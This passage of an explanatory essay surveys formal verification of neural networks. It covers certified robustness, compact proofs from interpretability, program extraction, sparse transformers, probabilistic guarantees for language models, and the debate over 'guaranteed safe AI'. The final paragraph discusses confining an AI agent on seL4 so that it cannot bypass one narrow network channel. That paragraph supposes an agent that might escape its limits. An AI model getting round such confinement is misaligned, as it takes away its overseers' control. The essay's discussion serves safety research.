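| Images | Permitted change per pixel | Network | Correct answers | Proved robust | Out of time |
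|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | normal | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | normal | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 1 | normal | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

Networks trained in the ordinary way classify well over 90% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, so even the weaker guarantee, robustness to changes of 2, lowers accuracy considerably. Requiring robustness to changes of 8 lowers it by another 26 percentage points. Training a network to be verified therefore means accepting more mistakes on ordinary photographs in exchange for a guarantee about changes that people would barely notice, much as the seL4 team accepted slower interrupts for the sake of its proof.

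The wide network classifies more images correctly than the normal one but has been proved robust on fewer. It may still be more robust. If all the images on which the verifier ran out of time were robust, the wide network would reach 74.6% robust accuracy and the normal one 72.6%. Ladner and colleagues point out that progress in training is of limited use if nobody can prove the resulting guarantees in a reasonable time.

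### Compact proofs from understanding a network

Local robustness covers only inputs close to the chosen ones. Proving something about all inputs without trying each one is easier if we know how the network works, which mechanistic interpretability researchers try to find out by reverse-engineering its weights. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turned such findings into proofs.

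The researchers trained small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each network has about 8,300 weights, and there are 16.8 million possible inputs. The networks learned a simple method. Each number gets about 3.4 times as much "attention" as a number one lower, so a 40 gets about 41 times as much as a 37. The network then copies the number with the most attention to the output.

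Gross and colleagues used this understanding to shorten the proof. For this type of network, they showed that an answer must be correct if the network also answers correctly on certain simpler inputs, which contain at most three different numbers. Checking only the simpler inputs takes far less work. They went on to replace parts of the network with approximations, which gave shorter proofs still. The table shows averages over 151 trained networks:

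| Method | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only the simpler inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also approximate parts of the network | 2 million | 70.2% |

Checking the simpler inputs cuts the work by a factor of about four million and loses less than five percentage points. In the last row, the network is just as accurate as before, but the proof establishes much less, because a proof has to assume the worst about anything it leaves unexplained. In one case, the team approximated several tables of weights separately, each with only a small error. Nobody could explain why the errors didn't build up when the network combined the tables, so the proof had to assume that they did. The resulting limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the proof established nothing useful.

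Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases no short explanation exists. That would be a serious obstacle for large networks, where unexplained errors can build up over many more layers. Legacy code rarely has this problem because, even if it is badly written, a programmer usually had some reason to expect each part to work.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes how compact proofs can also be used to test explanations that researchers have found by other means. A more faithful explanation should give a tighter bound, a shorter proof or both. A failed proof could therefore show that an explanation is missing something, even if nobody needs the theorem.

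### Extracting a program from a network

Researchers can try to replace a network's weights with ordinary code instead of proving something about the weights. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes MIPS, a system that does this for small recurrent networks. These networks read a sequence one item at a time and carry an internal state from one step to the next.

One of their networks adds two binary numbers. Its state consists of continuous values, but when the researchers recorded about 10,000 states, they found only four tight clusters. Four clusters can represent two bits, which here were the current digit of the answer and the carry. MIPS wrote down how the network moves between clusters as a table, then searched for the shortest formulas that fit. The resulting program is equivalent to this:

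```
carry = 0
for each pair of digits c, d:
    output c xor d xor carry
    carry = 1 if c + d + carry > 1, otherwise 0
```

This is the method children learn at school, in base two. The researchers then proved in Dafny that the program correctly adds any two binary numbers, not just those in the test set.

MIPS found a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks, although the networks for all 62 had perfect test scores. It failed on others because the states were too noisy to form clean clusters, or because the network stored information in continuous quantities that no small set of clusters could capture.

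The Dafny proof is about the extracted program, so it doesn't prove that the network is correct, just as theorems about Lean copies of CPython don't prove that CPython is. An owner can avoid this problem by using the program instead of the network, but people could have written a binary adder without training anything. Extraction would be much more valuable for tasks that nobody knows how to program, such as recognising a face, but so far there is little reason to think that short programs for those tasks exist.

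### Language models that people can read

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make the networks' structure simple during training. They trained language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each unit had few connections for a person to trace.

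For 20 simple tasks, they then searched for the smallest part of the model, or circuit, that could do each one. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar overall performance. One circuit, with 12 components and nine connections, determines whether a piece of text should close with a single or a double quotation mark. One component detects quotation marks, another records whether they are single or double, and a later one copies that record to the place where the text should end.

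Another circuit decides how many brackets should close a list by averaging a signal from opening brackets over the text so far. The researchers therefore predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. It did, and similar ordinary models made the same mistake. As with TimSort, studying how the program worked exposed a fault that depended on the size of the input.

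Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models, and had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial share of a sparse model's nonzero weights can be explained individually, a far larger share than in an ordinary model.

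Being able to read a circuit does not prove what it does. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* verified a circuit in a model the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, after replacing some of the trained components with small programs and removing an operation that was awkward to verify. The circuit has three connections and closes quotation marks, and the verification covers a fixed set of 1,280 prompts. Testing could also cover 1,280 prompts, so the approach will be more useful where it covers continuous ranges of internal values, which no test can exhaust. The paper does not aim to verify whole language models.

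### Proofs about ordinary language models

Almost all language models in use are dense, meaning that most of their weights are not zero, and these are the models most people want guarantees about. Users can type any prompt, and *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only run the model may have to try every prompt up to the chosen length. If a model recognises 50,000 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, there are about 10⁴⁷ prompts of ten tokens. The paper recommends proving properties only for sets of prompts with a regular structure that a verifier can describe compactly.

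Researchers have also extended local robustness to language models, which turn each token into a list of numbers before processing it. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) let those numbers vary slightly in the smallest GPT-2 model, which has 124 million parameters. They studied two components that earlier research, using only unchanged sentences, had labeled as detectors of repeated names. Under one small variation, they could prove that the first component kept its main focus in all 60 test sentences, but they could prove this for the second in only one.

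However, the guarantee doesn't cover replacing even one word, because variations two to four times larger than this one are still only 3–7% of the distance to the nearest different token. The results that span several layers are also weaker than proofs, since they rest partly on sampled estimates.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied the simplified networks that researchers often substitute for part of a language model in order to explain it. Such an explanation is reliable only if the simplified network behaves like the part it replaces. To check this, they built a network that subtracts one's output from the other's and used a verifier to bound the difference, much as an equivalence check compares Rust code with C code. The permitted inputs covered real changes of wording, including every combination of synonyms for the words in a sentence.

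For GPT-2, the differences were large, especially in later layers. Retraining the stand-in for one layer with a penalty on the bounds reduced the proved difference by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of its 20 most active features were guaranteed to survive a change of synonyms. The stand-in may not be the only cause, because GPT-2's own next-token prediction changed after 21% of single-synonym replacements. The verifiers could not handle the whole model, so the researchers checked each layer separately, on a region built from values observed at that layer.

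Since a language model usually picks each token at random according to computed probabilities, some researchers prove limits on the probability that its output has a given property. *BEAVER* (2025) does this for a single prompt by exploring the possible responses. Suppose it has examined responses with a total probability of 90%, of which those with the property account for 85% and those without it for 5%. The remaining responses may or may not have the property, so the true probability is between 85% and 95%. Exploring more responses narrows the range, and the user can stop at any time with a valid result. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) proves similar limits for a small model that plans the operations for making a part. That model scored 100% on its test set, but if it picks operations at random, it can produce a different plan on another run.

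These methods don't extend easily to all prompts. *Lumos* (2025) uses statistics instead of proof. It draws prompts at random from a defined collection and counts how many responses are acceptable. If all of 1,000 responses are acceptable, standard statistical methods give 95% confidence that the true rate is at least 99.6%. This works for a model of any size, but the result applies only to prompts drawn at random from that collection, and an attacker would look for prompts that produce unacceptable responses.

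### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

Some researchers want to avoid proofs about large networks by proving properties of the actions the networks are allowed to take. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) call building AI to provably meet human requirements "the only path which guarantees safe controlled AGI", where AGI means AI with general abilities at least as good as a person's. They argue that people can demand a safety proof for each action, even from a system nobody understands, because no system, however intelligent, can prove a false statement. AI agents that write proofs about software already work on this principle.

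*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of such approaches with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. In a chemical plant, for instance, the world model might predict how pressure responds to a valve, and the specification might set a maximum pressure. The system would carry out an action only with a proof that the pressure stays below the limit. Dalrymple and colleagues want developers of sufficiently dangerous systems to have to show that those systems are safe, as builders of other critical infrastructure do.

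The main objection is that nobody can write an adequate world model. In *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, a prover would need more accurate data about the present state of the world than anyone could collect. In the chemical plant, a pipe could burst despite a valid proof because the model left out corrosion. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar point about proposals that depend on predicting biological effects, which he calls "wildly past the state of the art".

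Supporters can reply that a world model doesn't have to be complete. Engineers who use Astrée give a range for each sensor instead of predicting its readings, and a plant's world model could likewise allow for a range of pipe strengths. seL4's proof also assumes that the hardware works, yet it is still valuable. This reply is convincing for machines whose possible failures engineers understand well, but it doesn't help much with harm that happens through people. A chatbot might talk someone into a dangerous decision, and nobody knows how to write a specification that rules this out while allowing useful advice.

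Supporters also argue that the limited use of formal methods in the past is a poor guide to the future, because AI will make both attacks and proofs much more powerful. Tegmark and Omohundro expected advances in automated theorem proving and mechanistic interpretability to make proofs routine. By late 2026 automated theorem proving had advanced greatly, as the proofs about 123 libraries show, but interpretability had not yet led to a proof of any comparable property of a large language model. Making proofs easier to produce also doesn't address Dickson's objection, which concerns what a proof would have to assume.

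The two sides also disagree about competition. Dalrymple and colleagues think AI with guarantees could keep up with AI without them, while Hatfield-Dodds expects developers who use verified tools instead of general AI to fall behind. The evidence from neural networks supports him when the guarantee restricts the network itself, since certified classifiers lose accuracy and sparse models need far more computation. The evidence is less clear when the proof covers only a check on the network's actions, because the developer can then use any network that produces acceptable actions often enough.

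Software that confines an AI system is the most practical place to start, because its specification doesn't need a model of the whole world. Engineers could run an AI agent in a compartment on seL4, as they did with the helicopter's camera software, and prove that the agent can reach the network only through one narrow channel. The proof would show that the agent can't bypass the channel, but harmful instructions or bad advice could still pass through it. Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to produce verified software of this kind, though not as a substitute for other work on AI safety.
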